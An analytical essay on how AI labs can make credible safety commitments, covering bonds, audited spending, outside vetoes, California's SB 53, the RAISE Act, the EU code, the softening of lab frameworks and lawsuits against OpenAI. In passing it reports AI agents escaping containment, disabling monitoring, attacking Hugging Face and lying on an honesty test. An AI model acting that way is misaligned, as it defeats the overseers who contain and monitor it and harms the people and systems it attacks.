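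These principles are cheap talk, so they can't separate careful labs from careless ones. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. Altman and Brockman did say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so the blogger Stephen Downes goes slightly too far in calling the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

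They also backed perplexity as a common measure of progress. InfoQ reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models (lower is better). OpenAI could therefore have made a precise promise, such as not to train a model scoring below 0.70 on this scale until it had a better way to monitor one. Scores depend on the test text, so an evaluator would have to choose the text and keep it secret.

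OpenAI's conduct is more informative than its principles. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the environment meant to contain it. But even a careless lab might stop to fix its controls after an escape. Anthropic says it delayed training without such an incident. If the training really was ready to begin, that delay is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pause.

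### Bonds, audited spending and a veto

A lab could commit itself to a stated promise by depositing money with an independent body, which would keep the money if the lab broke the promise. American law has long required coal-mining companies to post bonds of this kind, so that there is money to restore the land if they don't. The size of an AI lab's bond would have to suit the promise. This table again assumes that a lab gains 5 by being believed. A careful lab can still lose its bond through an accident or a bad ruling.

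| Promise | Careful lab's chance of losing the bond | Careless lab's chance | Bonds that only a careful lab would post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy to check | 5% | 50% | 10 to 100 |
| Clear but hard to check | 0.5% | 5% | 100 to 1,000 |
| Vague | 25% | 40% | 12.5 to 20 |

If breaches are hard to detect, the bond has to be ten times larger. If the promise is vague, careful labs lose their bonds almost as often as careless ones, so only a narrow range of bonds works and careful labs are reluctant to post any. A promise to wait 14 days would therefore suit a bond better than a promise of "adequate" safeguards. A careless lab might also post the bond and then keep its promise to avoid losing the money. Outsiders would then be wrong to think the lab was careful, but they could still rely on it to do what it promised.

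A bond would have to be enormous to deter a lab from breaking its promise. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares in November, so a $100 million bond would be about 0.1% of the proceeds. A lab might accept losing even several billion dollars if it thought that breaking its promise might win it a decisive lead.

Audited safety spending would be easier to arrange. A lab could publish how many employees and how much computing power it devotes to safety, and let an auditor check the payroll and compute records. Spending shows up in a company's costs, so it is harder to fake than good intentions. However, much of the cost is reducible, meaning the lab can earn it back. Suppose a lab spends 10 on safety and gets 6 back because customers prefer more reliable models. The net cost is 4, which even a careless lab would pay for a gain of 5. The dispute over OpenAI's compute pledge showed that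 the auditor would also need a strict definition of safety work. Without one, the lab could relabel ordinary product testing as safety. Staff transfers like Anthropic's are more informative, because a researcher who moves from pretraining to security leaves work that the company evidently valued.

A lab would bind itself most tightly by giving an outside body a veto over training or release. Suppose the body blocked 10% of a careful lab's models by mistake and 70% of a careless lab's, and each block cost the lab 10. The veto would then cost the careful lab an average of 1 per model and the careless lab 7. If accepting the veto were worth more than 4 but less than 7 per model to either lab, only the careful lab would accept it. But if the careless lab could choose a more lenient body that blocked only 40% of its models, its average cost would fall to 4 and it would accept too. The veto is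 therefore a credible signal only if labs can't choose a lenient body or withdraw the veto after a decision they dislike.

A listed company's directors might hesitate to give a veto to people with no duty to its shareholders. Anthropic has more freedom to do so than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Amodei already wants the government to be able to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He also argues that voluntary restraint can't protect the public if even one company refuses to join. That is a good reason to want a law, but also a reason for a lab to fear a veto that applies to it alone. Anthropic could limit that danger by letting an outside body delay each new model for up to 60 days, the shortest wait Amodei wants to impose on everyone.

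## Laws that penalise broken or misleading safety statements

A legislature can bind a lab that finds it hard to bind itself. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets large labs choose most of what they promise in their safety frameworks, but the state can fine them for breaking those promises.

### What California requires

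California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It requires them to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights, and manage the dangers of using their models internally. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

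A lab breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of its models, how it manages those risks, or whether it is complying with its framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They also let labs keep risk assessments of internal models private if they send the state confidential summaries.

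A fine of $1 million is tiny for these companies, so the law probably does more to raise *p*, the chance that someone notices a breach. Labs must report serious incidents within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. Employees who face retaliation for reporting problems can sue, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

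Stelling and colleagues point out that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as violating a framework. If a lab promised "adequate" safeguards and they failed, a court would have to decide whether they had still been adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for setting no minimum safety measures.

### New York and Europe

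New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators first passed would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped this ban.

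The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks throughout the company, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not appear to have fined a frontier lab under these rules yet. The code's requirements are more substantive than SB 53's, but a lab still has a large say in what "acceptable" means.

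### How a fine can make promises vaguer

If a state penalises a company for breaking its written safety commitments, the company can protect itself by making fewer of them. Suppose a lab could make ten specific promises. The first would earn it trust from customers and staff worth $1 million, the second $900,000, and so on down to $100,000 for the tenth. Without a fine for broken promises, the lab makes all ten and fulfils five.

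Now suppose the state fines the lab for every breach. The lab takes more care, but accidents and misjudgements still lead it to break one promise in four. Each promise therefore costs the lab a quarter of the fine on average, and it makes only the promises that are worth more than that. The table compares the outcomes with and without a law requiring at least six specific promises.

| Fine per breach | Promises made, no minimum | Promises kept | Promises made, minimum of six | Promises kept |
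|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| $1 million | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| $3 million | 3 | 2.25 | 6 | 4.5 |
| $10 million | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

A small fine helps, because the extra care the lab takes outweighs the loss from the promises it drops. But if the law sets no minimum for what the lab must promise, raising the fine from $1 million to $3 million cuts the number of promises the lab keeps from 6 to 2.25, and a fine of $10 million leaves nothing to enforce. The lab would replace the dropped promises with vague words like "appropriate".

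Requiring at least six promises stops the lab from escaping in this way. With a fine of $10 million per breach, six promises cost it $15 million in expected fines and earn it only $4.5 million in trust, but it will accept that loss if the alternative is to stop doing business in California. The requirement may also lead the lab to promise no more than six, as it does at the two higher fines.

The legal minimum also has to be specific. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, but a lab can cover them vaguely. A stronger rule would make the lab name a test for each danger, a score that triggers action, and the action it will take. Someone independent would still have to check that the score wasn't set too high.

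SB 53's good-faith exemption doesn't solve this problem, because it covers misleading statements and not failures to follow the framework. A lab that sincerely promises something difficult and falls short can still be fined. The ban on misleading statements adds to the penalties for lying, and the laboratory experiments suggested that this may lead people to replace false statements with vague ones.

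The risk of lawsuits, like the risk of fines, gives companies a reason to disclose less. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this problem with AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. Full disclosure could expose a developer to copyright or privacy suits that would cost much more than the penalty for disclosing too little. A detailed safety framework could likewise give evidence to people suing the lab under other laws.

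### Anthropic's two documents

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

Critics suspect that the legal document is the weaker one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, that the document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how labs change their frameworks, found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can't check the company's published list of changes against them.

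| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; some coverage of harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated AI research |
| Threshold for automated research | Revised in July 2026 to match the voluntary policy | Revised 16 days earlier |
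| Internal models | No binding provisions, according to Calvin | Risk Reports cover those that add significant risk |
| Record of changes | A short list, without the earlier texts | Earlier texts, with marked-up comparisons for most revisions |
| Fine for not following it | Up to $1 million per violation | None under SB 53's duty to follow a framework |

The legal text isn't vaguer in every respect. It covers more dangers than the voluntary policy, which GovAI notes no longer mentions cyber operations or radiological and nuclear risks. Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. The theory predicts the opposite for a precise, risky promise, although a promise of audits is fairly easy to keep.

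Having two documents may be better than having one, because Anthropic might publish fewer ambitious goals if each one exposed it to a fine. But having two also limits which commitments SB 53 can protect. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure that labs' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Yet the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge from the voluntary policy in February. The ban on misleading statements may still apply indirectly to the voluntary policy, for instance if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following it.

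### Have other labs softened their frameworks?

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere 75% of the time. The share was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, so companies were already softening their frameworks and the law did not visibly speed this up.

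The duty to justify changes did not make them easier to see either. When companies published an account of what they had revised, it did not clearly identify 60% of material changes before the law and 67% afterwards. Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. SB 53 requires a lab to explain why it changed its framework, but not to list each promise it changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list.

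These comparisons rest on a handful of revisions, and Zhu and several language models did all the coding. Labs could also have weakened their commitments before 1 January, since the governor had signed the law in September. But xAI's revision, published two days before the law took effect, doesn't fit this explanation, because it strengthened three commitments and weakened one.

Individual changes are more revealing than the averages:

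- **xAI** dropped its rule against deploying a model that lied at least half the time on the MASK honesty test. In June 2026 it replaced the number with general criteria and an unspecified "margin of security".
- **Microsoft** had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to twelve, "to align with regulatory obligations".
- **Meta** had said it would not release a model with a "high" level of risk. Since April 2026 it may do so if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. But the same revision added 57 commitments, so Meta hardly responded to the law by writing less.
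- **Google DeepMind** removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for accelerating AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. It did this in September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53.

xAI's change fits the prediction best. Its MASK rule was exact, xAI had already released a model that scored above the limit, and a similar release in 2026 could have brought a fine. But xAI's new wording about "systemic risk" also resembles the European code, so the company may have been trying to satisfy European regulators. Microsoft's change is a clearer example of a legal minimum pulling a more ambitious promise down.

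### The complaints against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by High models themselves before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

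OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. It was confident that it had complied with the law. California does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

So OpenAI used an ambiguity in its own text as a defence. In insurance cases, courts often interpret an unclear clause against the insurer that drafted it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, labs would have a reason to write clearly. But courts might hesitate to do so, because they are usually cautious about imposing penalties under unclear rules.

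The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September, which Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a separate legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. But OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which the Midas Project counted as at least three violations.

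This promise was much easier to check, since anyone could look for the tiers in the documents that accompanied each model. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's break-in had made most pressing. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, it could settle much of the dispute by publishing them.

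Both accusations came from a small nonprofit that read the company's documents closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had done little to assess whether labs follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and there is no standardised external audit. A precise promise may therefore be more likely than a vague one to attract an accusation.

### California's lawsuit

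On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the case relies on two older bodies of law: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

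The suit relies partly on what OpenAI told the public. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also accuses the company of failing to follow its internal policies. But the complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and it focuses more on the impression OpenAI gave than on any numbered promise in a framework.

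One allegation is unusually concrete. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A court can compare those numbers without deciding what "robust" means, though it would still have to decide whether the lower number misled anyone.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's published findings against it, including its report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Other labs may conclude that publishing such findings is risky, although hiding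 them could be riskier if investigators later found them.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from both OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 a violation. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

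The nuisance claim depends on whether OpenAI endangered the public, regardless of what the company promised, so a lab can't reduce its legal exposure by publishing a vaguer framework. But a court would have to judge the safety of AI development without a detailed standard to apply.

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A federal law could narrow that role. In October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause, which it admitted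 was "not precise enough".

### Puffery and Anthropic's share sale

American securities law gives companies another reason to choose general words. Investors can sue over false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, but courts dismiss suits over "puffery", meaning praise or assurances too general for anyone to rely on.

Courts have treated general statements differently from specific ones. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which the chief executive had broken, because it considered the code aspirational. In 2019 another court rejected claims based on the health insurer Cigna's general statements that it had policies for complying with the law. But in 2014 the same court allowed a case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar-panel maker, to proceed. Its share-offering documents gave investors specific details to rely on, describing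 pollution-control equipment and teams that monitored it around the clock, but did not disclose that the company was failing to prevent serious pollution.

By this standard, a promise to develop AI responsibly is probably puffery, but a statement that Anthropic filters every exchange for help with biological weapons would not be. Such a statement could have been grounds for a lawsuit, because Anthropic left those filters off for its contractors for 11 months. Lawyers who draft share-offering documents therefore have good reason to remove exact assurances about safety.

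Companies have more reason to be specific in their warnings than in their safety commitments. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. A specific warning helps protect the company from such claims. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November, for example, warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

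Similar reasons may explain why Anthropic announced in the same filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as merely possible when it has already materialised, so Anthropic could have faced a claim if it had kept saying only that it might soon meet the threshold. The legal protection Congress gives many forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Securities law may therefore have led Anthropic to make a clearer admission than its own policy had.

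But other people can use such warnings in court. Within days, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's insurance warning as evidence that the companies know how dangerous their work is.

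Investors' lawsuits can enforce safety promises only when a breach costs investors money. If Anthropic broke a specific promise and its shares rose because it had pulled ahead of a rival, investors would have no loss to claim, however much the breach endangered everyone else.
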